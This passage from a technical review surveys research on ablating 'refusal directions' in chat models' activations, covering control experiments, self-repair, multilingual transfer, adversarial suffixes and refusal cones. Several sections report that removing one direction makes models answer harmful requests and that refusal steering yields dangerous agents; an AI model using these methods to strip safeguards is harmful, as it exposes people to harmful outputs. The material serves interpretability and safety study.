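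Refusal subspaces are far smaller, and removing random subspaces of the same size usually has little effect. Nakamura, for example, found that removing three random directions left refusal rates at 94% to 99% in three models, while removing the three leading principal components left them at 0% to 80%.

A random subspace of the same rank usually contains much less of the activation than the subspace being tested. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average. If the refusal direction holds 10% of the squared length, ablating it removes about 400 times as much. A fairer control is a direction computed in the same way but unrelated to harm.

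Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran both controls on models that take spoken requests. They measured a refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for opening words such as "Sorry" with its scores for words such as "Sure". At one layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the difference in means between harmful and benign requests lowered the margin by 7.10. Ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02. Ablating directions that separated one group of benign requests from another changed it by 0.47 on average and 1.89 at most.

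A control can also be too similar to the direction it is meant to test. Luo and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly chosen pair differences before averaging them, which is a common way to scramble the labels. A quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 outperformed the original, but all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. They were nearly copies, so their success is weak evidence against the original.

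Researchers also need to check that the ablated model still writes coherent text and performs as well on unrelated tasks. A random control cannot replace these checks, because an important direction may support both refusal and ordinary language.

Even if the model is undamaged, the direction may represent something other than harm. In Foo and Lee's main experiment, the harmful requests were natural commands, while the benign ones came from a fixed set of templates. When they recalculated the direction using naturally worded benign prompts, the drop in the margin shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. They therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harmfulness.

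A lower margin does not always change the reply either. The table shows the drop in margin and the share of refusals that became harmful answers for the four models tested on new categories of harm.

| Model | Margin before | Drop in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | 7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | 5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | 7.69 | 10% |
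| DeSTA | 8.18 | 6.03 | 0% |

The starting margin minus the drop is negative for the first two models and positive for the last two. This would explain most of the pattern, although the starting margins and the drops come from separate runs. A researcher who looked only at the drops would conclude that the ablation worked about equally well on all four models.

### If refusal does not fall

If ablating a direction leaves refusal intact, there are at least four possible reasons. The model may not use the direction, it may hold the same information elsewhere, later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed, or the researcher may have estimated the direction badly.

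The last row of the BERT table probably shows an unused property. A probe could identify the end of a phrase with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. The result also depends on the setting. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the same property lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%.

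The effect of a bad estimate is easy to calculate. Let $t$ be the unit direction that the model uses, let $s$ be the activation's component along it, and let $e$ be an estimate with cosine $c$ to $t$. Ablating $e$ from $s\,t$ leaves $s(t - c\,e)$, whose component along $t$ is

$$s(1 - c^2).$$

Ablating the estimate $e$ leaves 19% of the original component along the true direction $t$ if their cosine is 0.9, and 71% if it is 0.54. Adding $e$ works much better even then, because each unit of $e$ still moves the activation by 0.54 along $t$, and roughly doubling the amount added makes up for the error. A poor estimate can therefore cause a behavior when added but barely reduce it when ablated.

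A 2026 forum study found this combination in tests of directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on what the post describes as four model families. The tests checked whether each direction detected the behavior, steered it when added or subtracted, and silenced it when ablated. Every direction steered the behavior, but not all silenced it. The last column gives the cosine between the difference in means and a corrected version of it.

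| Model and behavior | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating a logistic regression direction | Cosine with corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it | 0.92 or more |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not reduce it | Failed at three of four checkpoints | 0.12 |

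Neither way of estimating the direction was always better. The post states that every direction had an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table gives 0.49 for the difference in means on Mistral, so that direction may have failed at detection too.

The author blames confounds in the difference in means, such as length or formality. To correct for them, the author uses a simple form of whitening, which removes the largest principal component of the variation among prompts with the same label, and then recalculates the difference. On Gemma, the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 percentage points. Its cosine with the original direction was 0.54. If the corrected direction were exactly the true one, the first ablation would have left 71% of the relevant component in place.

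A bad estimate can even make refusal more likely, as the original direction did on Gemma. Write the estimate as $e = c\,t + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,q$, where $q$ is the confound, and let $u$ be the activation's component along $q$. Ablating $e$ then leaves a component along $t$ of

$$s(1 - c^2) - u\,c\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

For $c = 0.54$, $s = 1$ and $u = -1$, this is 1.16, so the ablation increases the component it was supposed to remove.

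The author turned the remedy into a rule that keeps the original direction if its cosine with the corrected one is at least 0.80, uses the corrected one otherwise, and then checks by ablation that the behavior changes. The rule found a working direction in 17 of 22 combinations and returned none for the other five.

The author counts all 22 as correct, but chose the threshold using the same data. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same answers, but the chosen one may not work for other models or behaviors. In the five negative cases, a direction the author didn't try might still have worked.

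### Testing one layer at a time

Foo and Lee also tested whether the layers where harmfulness is easiest to read are the ones that matter for refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the projection onto the difference in means separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly at every layer they tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. The effects of ablation varied enormously:

| Layer | Change in refusal margin |
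|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 |
| 14 | −2.51 |
| 16 | −7.10 |
| 17 | −9.19 |
| 20 | −5.43 |

The templates probably made the benign requests easier to recognize, which would help explain the near-perfect AUROC. But the requests were equally easy to recognize at layers 8 and 16, so ease of recognition cannot explain why one ablation had about 70 times the effect of the other.

Foo and Lee then tried to reverse the ablation at layer 16. They recorded each prompt's component along the direction at the last token, ablated the direction at all tokens, and added the recorded value back at all of them. This restored 95% of the lost margin, while a random control restored none. The procedure nearly undoes the ablation at the last token by construction, so the more informative result is that this one value could replace the separate values at all the earlier tokens.

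The model may use the information at layer 8 even though ablation there has a small effect, because later layers may recompute the direction from other parts of the activation. Ablating layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this result can't show whether later layers recomputed the direction.

Another forum experiment compared three ways of ablating refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 harmful prompts. The author found the single layer whose ablation stopped the most refusals. Removing that layer's direction from every layer left only 3% of replies matching a list of refusal keywords. Removing each layer's own difference-in-means direction also left 3%, and doing so at every layer except the one found earlier left 2%. The author read the replies and found that the remaining "refusals" under the first two methods were harmful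 answers that contained a listed keyword.

The author concludes that no single layer is necessary and that refusal is redundant across layers. The ablation still worked without the best layer, which supports the first conclusion in a limited sense, but the experiment doesn't establish redundancy. The ablation at the next layer acts on the same residual stream one step later, and the directions in neighboring layers may be very similar. If they are, that ablation would remove most of what the skipped one left in place, whether or not other layers held their own copies. The experiment also covers only one model.

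### Self-repair by later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers now call this self-repair. It can make an important component look unimportant because the behavior partly survives the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2. Changes in later components made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It varied widely from token to token and was usually incomplete, though sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss.

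Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization. The network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before using it. Ablation tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for 30% of the self-repair they measured.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rest needs no special repair mechanism. On their account, some later components push against the ablated one all the time. Ablation takes away what they were opposing, so their opposition fades and they appear to step in. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

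$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal has its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between the two classes, and at −1 it has the value of the opposite class. A negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 directions tested in four models, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component that only switched on after a loss would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

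The task was judging statements true or false, so these results do not show how much self-repair occurs in refusal. If it occurs, ablating a direction at only one layer will understate the direction's importance. Ablating it at every layer stops later layers from restoring it, but they may still compensate along other directions.

### Removing to zero or to the harmless average

Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows that deleting a component is not neutral. In the two-number example, the unsafe average has a component of 6.4 along $\hat{r}$ ($\lambda = 1$) and the safe average has 1.4 ($\lambda = -1$). Ablation sets the component to zero ($\lambda = -1.56$), which is further from the unsafe average than a typical safe prompt is.

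Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed setting the component to its average on harmless prompts instead:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x) + \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot \bar{x}^{\text{safe}})$$

In the example, this moves the unsafe average (4, 5) onto the safe average (1, 1). The researcher can then add a multiple of the difference in means to set the component to any level between the two averages or beyond them, so the level no longer depends on the prompt.

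Marshall and colleagues tested this method on ten models. On Llama 3 8B, it controlled refusal more consistently across harmful and harmless prompts than addition alone. It differed most clearly from ordinary ablation on an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Setting the component to zero made the model produce nonsense, while setting it to its average on harmless prompts left the model coherent. If setting the component to zero stops refusal but setting it to the harmless average does not, zero was probably an abnormal value for that model.

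The choice of removal method also affected amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues removed directions one classifier at a time until no classifier worked, which is why they removed so many. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random projections did more damage than this method in two of three cases, but not more than mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise. Mean projection removes the differences between class averages.

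The other comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Ablating the difference in means makes the two averages equal on the prompts used to calculate that difference, so removing one direction is enough to meet the condition on those prompts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC when the averages are equal, because AUROC measures ranking and the theorem concerns average loss. This may help explain why Llorente-Saguer could still partly separate the prompts after removing the difference in means.

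LEACE meets the same condition with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For two classes with difference in means $r$ and overall average $\mu$, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - r\,\frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot r}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} r.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations, and $w$ points the same way as the LDA direction described earlier. LEACE uses $w$ to measure how much to remove and then subtracts that amount along $r$, whereas ordinary ablation uses $r$ for both steps.

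The smallest edit may not be the best one for changing behavior. In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse. This may be because LEACE centers activations on the average of all prompts, which lies between the harmful and harmless averages, so some of the refusal signal may remain.

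## Does removing one direction stop a model from refusing?

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that ablating a single direction largely stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work found that ablation has a similar effect in many languages, but that in some models one direction accounts for only part of the refusal behavior.

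### How the direction was chosen

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For safety training, the Gemma and Llama developers used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of several replies, while the Qwen and Yi developers used fine-tuning without it. A result that holds in both groups is less likely to depend on one training method.

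The harmful prompts for extracting directions came from three public collections, and the 32 for choosing among those directions came from a fourth, HarmBench. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. No prompt appeared in more than one of the extraction, selection and test sets.

Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate $r$, the difference in means from one layer and closing token, on the selection prompts:

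- $B(r)$ is the average log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts when the candidate is ablated.
- $I(r)$ is the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts when the candidate is added.
- $K(r)$ is how much ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, measured by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

They then chose the candidate that reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions:

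$$\min_r B(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(r) > 0, \quad K(r) < 0.1, \quad l < 0.8L$$

Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, so the first condition rejects directions that cannot make refusal more likely than not. The second rejects directions whose removal changes the model's output too much on ordinary requests. The third rejects directions from the last fifth of the model's $L$ layers. These can lie close to the directions for individual output words, so ablating one might only stop the model from writing the "I" of "I cannot".

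A direction met all the conditions in every model, though sometimes only just. The table shows five of the 13.

| Model | Depth of the chosen layer | $B$ | $I$ | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 78% | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 7B | 50% | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 13B | 65% | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3 8B | 38% | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 31% | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

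Qwen 72B has the weakest ablation score of all 13 models, but its log-odds of −4.2 still correspond to a refusal probability of about 1.4%. Adding the direction was less reliable. Llama-3 70B scored 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 53%, barely above the cutoff.

### Refusal before and after

The main test ablated the direction at every layer and token while models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a separate benchmark. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

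At least 14% of replies therefore contained no refusal phrase but still counted as safe. The ablation removed nearly all explicit refusals in this model, but it did not make every answer harmful.

Arditi and colleagues also ran the opposite test, adding the difference in means at one layer while each model read 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models refused many of these requests, which they normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

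They also checked whether ablation only blocks the wording of refusals. The ablated Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, but it no longer used those words to turn down the request.

An adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text placed after a harmful request, can stop a model from refusing without any direct edit to its activations. Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked on many prompts and ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests with and without it. The suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length left the similarity high.

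An adversarial suffix reduced both the direction's strength and refusal without anyone editing the activations, which supports the ablation result. Part of the drop in strength came from the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but with the suffix present they attended mostly to the suffix. However, the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model, and the suffix may have changed other things that also matter for refusal.

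### Damage to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on permanently ablated versions of the models. The table gives scores before and after ablation for four of the 13 models.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Resisting common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
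| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Most changes outside TruthfulQA were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was the main exception, losing more than six points in mathematics. These benchmarks were run without the chat template, so they are weak evidence of how well the models hold a conversation.

Ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes or misinformation, and a good answer may have to reject the question's premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B answered that there was no evidence for this, while the ablated version suggested reasons for a cover-up. So ablation seems to affect some behavior close to refusal, which a benchmark of arithmetic or general knowledge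 would not show.

A more sensitive test is cross-entropy loss, which rises when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next. Arditi and colleagues measured it on each original model's replies to harmless prompts. Ablation raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.068, depending on the model.

Subtracting the whole difference in means at a single layer stopped refusal about as well as ablation did. In Llama-3 8B, both methods left stock refusal phrases in 1% of replies. But subtraction raised the loss by 0.246, compared with 0.018 for ablation. These increases mean that the typical probability the model gave to each next token fell by about 22% with subtraction and 2% with ablation.

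This is probably because harmless prompts already have a low component along the direction, so subtracting a fixed amount pushes it well below its usual range.

### Is the direction "both necessary and sufficient"?

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They tested necessity by ablating the direction at every layer, which showed that refusal in these tests depended on the direction being available somewhere in the network, but didn't show where. They tested sufficiency by adding the direction at one chosen layer, which left the rest of the network free to respond to it.

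The researchers chose the candidate direction whose ablation reduced refusal most, so testing it on the same prompts would have been circular. They chose it using 32 prompts from HarmBench and tested it on 100 from JailbreakBench. They also changed the measure, from the probability of an opening word to the content of the whole reply. Lucky selection on the 32 prompts can't explain a fall from 95% to 1% on the other 100.

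Selecting the direction from many candidates does narrow the claim, though. The experiment shows that at least one candidate has both effects, but it provides much less evidence about a difference in means taken from an arbitrary layer. The filter on $I(r)$ also rejects any direction that stops refusal when ablated but cannot cause it when added, so every reported direction was bound to have some power to cause refusal. It was not guaranteed that any candidate would pass, but at least one did in each of the 13 models. Arditi and colleagues call the paper an existence proof and say that their extraction method is probably not the best one.

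Passing both tests doesn't make a direction unique either. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the two numbers in its activation add up to more than 3.5. Harmful prompts have the activation (3, 3) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the sums are 6 and 2, and the model refuses only the harmful prompts.

- Ablating the first axis changes a harmful prompt to (0, 3). The sum is 3, and refusal stops.
- Adding 2 along the first axis changes a harmless prompt to (3, 1). The sum is 4, and refusal starts.

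The first axis passes both tests, and by symmetry so does the second. But the model's decision depends only on the diagonal direction (1, 1). A direction can therefore be necessary and sufficient in this experimental sense while only partly matching the one the model uses.

The tests also don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" to describe its effect, and they acknowledge that it may represent harm, danger or something with no simple name.

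### System prompts can restore safe behavior

The strongest evidence in the original study that a model can refuse without this direction comes from tests with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. Arditi and colleagues gave ablated models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

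| Model | Original model, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. With this prompt, the ablated 7B model still gave no harmful answer to 77% of the requests, and the ablated 70B model gave none to 96%. Someone who saw only the results without system prompts would greatly overestimate how much of Llama-2's safe behavior depends on this one direction.

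Qwen's default system prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant, so differences in prompt wording could have explained the difference between Qwen and Llama-2. To test this, Arditi and colleagues gave the ablated Qwen models Llama-2's system prompt. The harmful-answer rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model.

They then tested both 7B models under 12 system-prompt conditions. Llama-2's harmful-answer rate averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2 seems to respond much more strongly to written instructions in general.

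It is unclear how the instructions work inside the ablated Llama-2 models. They may produce refusal through a different direction. Alternatively, the chosen direction may be a poor match for a model reading a system prompt, because the chat templates listed for extracting the directions contain none. Extracting a new direction with the system prompt present would help separate these explanations. HarmBench measures harmful answers, so some of the safe replies may be evasive or useless answers instead of refusals.

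### The same direction in other languages

If a direction reflected only English refusal phrases, removing it should have little effect on refusals in Arabic or Korean. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating the prompts Arditi and colleagues used into 13 other languages. They selected the direction in nearly the same way, but allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.2 instead of 0.1. For each language, they tested models on 572 harmful prompts, translated the replies back into English and used a classifier to decide whether the model had complied.

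Ablating the English direction substantially raised compliance in every model and language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablating any of these three directions raised compliance to close to or above 90% in nearly all the languages.

Yoruba was the exception, mainly because the models seldom refused in Yoruba even before ablation. Compared with 1.9% in English, the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, so ablation had little refusal to remove there. Gemma-2-9B complied less often in Yoruba, and ablating the English direction raised its compliance from 57% to 87%.

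Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma-2-9B then complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. This is an easier test of whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal than making a model refuse a question about yoga, because these requests are harmful and may already be close to triggering refusal.

The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. This is weaker evidence than the ablations. The prompts were translations of each other, so they would share most confounds, which would make the directions more alike.

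Models refuse less often outside English, even though the direction is the same. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in other languages. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in four other languages. On this account, the refusal mechanism works in every language but receives a weaker signal in most of them.

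The scores do not fit this explanation perfectly. Yoruba had the highest of the four non-English scores in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.32, even though the model refused least often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score despite the group being close to the harmless prompts. A more direct measure would be how far harmful prompts in each language extend along the refusal direction.

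### Would another training run give the same result?

Each of the 13 models in the original study is a single checkpoint, one saved set of weights from one training run. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so some findings about a checkpoint may not hold for another model trained the same way.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters for jailbreaks. One part of their study used 12 one-billion-parameter models from three pretraining runs on the same data. The model from each run was safety-trained four separate times on the same examples, in a different order each time. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each of the 12 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

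These rates had a correlation of 0.985 between models from the same pretraining run, after correction for sampling noise, and 0.814 between models from different runs. In a larger set of 150 models, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run and 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

The refusal direction may vary less between training runs than the best jailbreak does. Ablation worked in 13 models with different developers, sizes and training data, so the basic effect probably doesn't depend on chance in training. The best layer, and how easily adding the direction causes refusal, could be less stable. In the original study, the chosen layers ranged from 26% to 78% of the way through the network, but the models differed in many ways, so chance in training is only one possible reason.

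### Newer models

The original experiments used chat models released by early 2024, and later tests of adding the direction have been less convincing. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) added a difference-in-means direction to Qwen3-14B while it answered 240 harmless prompts. Without the intervention, the model refused none of them.

| Amount added, as a multiple of the difference in means | Coherent replies that were refusals | Incoherent replies |
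|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 18% |
| 2 | too few to measure | 91% |
| 3 | none to measure | 100% |

Adding the direction at the strength that Arditi and colleagues used made the model refuse only a third of harmless prompts. Adding more raised this to about half before the text became incoherent. The direction could cause refusal in this model, but no strength that kept the text coherent made the model refuse most harmless prompts.

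*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) found that steering based on refusal directions nearly eliminated refusal in AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. The result held for agents from four open-weight model families. However, such steering can use one direction or several, so this result alone does not support the claim that removing a single direction stops refusal.

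*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested a single direction on one model each from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. It removed the direction only from what one layer adds to the residual stream, which is much narrower than ablation at every layer. This eliminated refusal in two models and roughly halved it in the third. Probes for moral content remained perfectly accurate in all three, so the loss of refusal did not come from a general loss of information about right and wrong.

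The third model's remaining refusals could come from other layers writing to the same direction, or from other directions that the difference in means does not capture. Ablating the same direction at every layer would test the first possibility. If the model still refused, the next step would be to remove other directions too.

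## How many directions must be removed?

If a model still refuses after researchers ablate one direction, they can ablate more directions, one at a time, and plot the refusal rate against the number removed, $k$. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the number needed as the value of $k$ at which the curve levels off. Each direction removed up to that point should lower the refusal rate further.

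By this measure, the number of directions that must be removed ranges from one to about 20, even for a single model. Much of this variation comes from how researchers find the directions, so a curve that falls slowly doesn't by itself show that refusal has many dimensions.

### Nakamura's curves for three models

Nakamura subtracted a base model's activations from those of its safety-trained version, using the same chat template for both, and ablated the leading principal components of the resulting before-and-after matrix. The ablation covered layers from 45% to 70% of the way through each network. The table gives, for two of the models, the share of 100 harmful prompts each refused.

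| Directions removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, random directions | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

Removing one direction almost completely stopped the third model, Gemma-2-9B, from refusing. Removing three reduced its refusal rate from 99% to 0%, while removing three random directions left it at 99%.

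Llama's curve goes back up between three and five directions. A rise of 12 points on 100 prompts is more than chance would usually produce, and a simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose a later layer decides whether to refuse from the score $g \cdot x$. Along a full set of perpendicular directions, this score is a sum of separate contributions:

$$g \cdot x = \sum_i (g \cdot v_i)(v_i \cdot x)$$

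Ablating $v_i$ removes its term from the score. If the term is negative, the score rises and the model becomes more likely to refuse. Nakamura tested single directions on Llama and found no clear example of this, since ablating any one of the second to fifth components made little difference. Nakamura suggests that several directions carry overlapping information, but notes that the data allow other explanations.

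The components' order by variance differs from their order by effect on refusal, so a researcher who removes the highest-variance components first may remove several irrelevant ones before reaching one that matters. The refusal curve then falls more slowly than it would if the components were removed in order of their effect.

The choice of matrix adds to this problem because the matrix's first component overlaps only weakly with the difference in means. Given the average overlap across layers, the $1 - c^2$ rule from earlier implies that ablating this component leaves 88% of the activation's extent along the difference in means for Llama, 85% for Gemma and 97% for Qwen.

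That makes the Gemma result puzzling. The overlap may be much higher in the ablated layers than on average, or the ablation may have removed something the model needs to behave like a chat assistant. Nakamura scored refusal by searching for 15 keywords and reports no measure of coherence or capability after ablation, so a model that wrote nonsense would have counted as one that had stopped refusing.

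Nakamura compared keyword matching with a language model judge on 150 Llama replies and reports 100% agreement. The description is unclear, because it also mentions seven replies that contained a refusal keyword but that the judge marked as compliant, which seems to contradict that figure. The check covered only Llama with zero, three or five directions removed, and the large drops in refusal occurred outside those conditions.

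### One direction was enough for the same Llama model

Wang, Miehling and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, along with Qwen2.5-3B. They subtracted activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones within the trained model, and ablated one, two, three or five directions in the middle third of the layers. They counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and not a refusal.

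Removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests in both models, and removing more brought little improvement. On the Qwen model, removing three or five directions began to make the text incoherent. The same Llama model needed one direction in this study but about 20 in Nakamura's. The most obvious reason is that Nakamura's matrix describes everything that training changed, including much besides refusal, though the two studies also used different layers and scoring.

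The extraction method also mattered within the study. Directions from uncentred SVD and from averaging worked on Llama, but directions from PCA did not. This is expected if the mean difference is the important part, because PCA subtracts it before looking for components.

The result did not extend to every kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse all requests, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fusion. Removing the direction for harmful requests had little effect on these refusals. The team then extracted new directions by comparing refusing and compliant replies to the same harmless questions. Even with five of these removed, Llama kept refusing, and the Qwen model changed its behavior but became incoherent.

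They conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry. The result may instead come from measuring activations at the wrong position, since an activation at the end of a finished reply may mainly reflect what the model has already written rather than what made it refuse. The experiment covers two small models, with 50 prompts per test.

### Refusal cones

Other researchers have asked how many different directions would work if ablated one at a time. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. An $N$-dimensional cone contains every combination of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that are not negative:

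$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\middle|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Weighted sums of two perpendicular refusal directions fill only the quarter of the plane between them, because the weights can't be negative. A negative weight would add the opposite of a refusal direction, which would make the model less likely to refuse.

They searched for directions by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector to reduce a penalty, instead of by averaging activations. They kept the model's weights fixed. The penalty was low if a direction met three conditions: ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left answers to harmless prompts unchanged. To find a cone, they applied the same penalty to its edges and to random directions inside it, and kept the edges perpendicular to each other.

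Each cone was tested by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. Every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions that affected refusal, but the least effective directions got worse as the dimension grew. This happened faster in smaller models, and in Gemma 2 2B the results deteriorated beyond four dimensions.

Ablating any one direction from a five-dimensional cone is supposed to work, so such a cone is, if anything, evidence that removing one direction is enough. It doesn't show that five must be removed, or even that the model uses more than one.

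The toy model from the previous section makes this clear. It refuses when its two numbers add up to more than 3.5, so its decision depends only on the diagonal. Harmful prompts have the activation (3, 3) and harmless ones (1, 1). For a unit direction at an angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90° from the first axis, the sums after each intervention are

$$\text{ablation, harmful: } 6 - 3(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2, \qquad \text{adding 2 units, harmless: } 2 + 2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta).$$

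The first is at most 3, so refusal always stops, and the second is at least 4, so refusal always starts. The whole quarter-plane is a two-dimensional refusal cone around the only direction that matters.

A five-dimensional cone can also surround a single direction that matters for refusal, if removing 20% of the component along that direction is enough to stop refusal. The squared cosines between that direction and five mutually perpendicular ones add up to at most 1, so all five can have a cosine of about 0.45 with it. Ablating any one of the five would then remove 20% of the component. The cone's edges would have the weakest effect, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that the edges tend to fail first.

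Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the directions have different effects. They sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this produced more harmful answers than ablating one optimized direction and sampling the same number of random replies, but the advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew.

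### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - v(v \cdot x)\big) = r \cdot x$$

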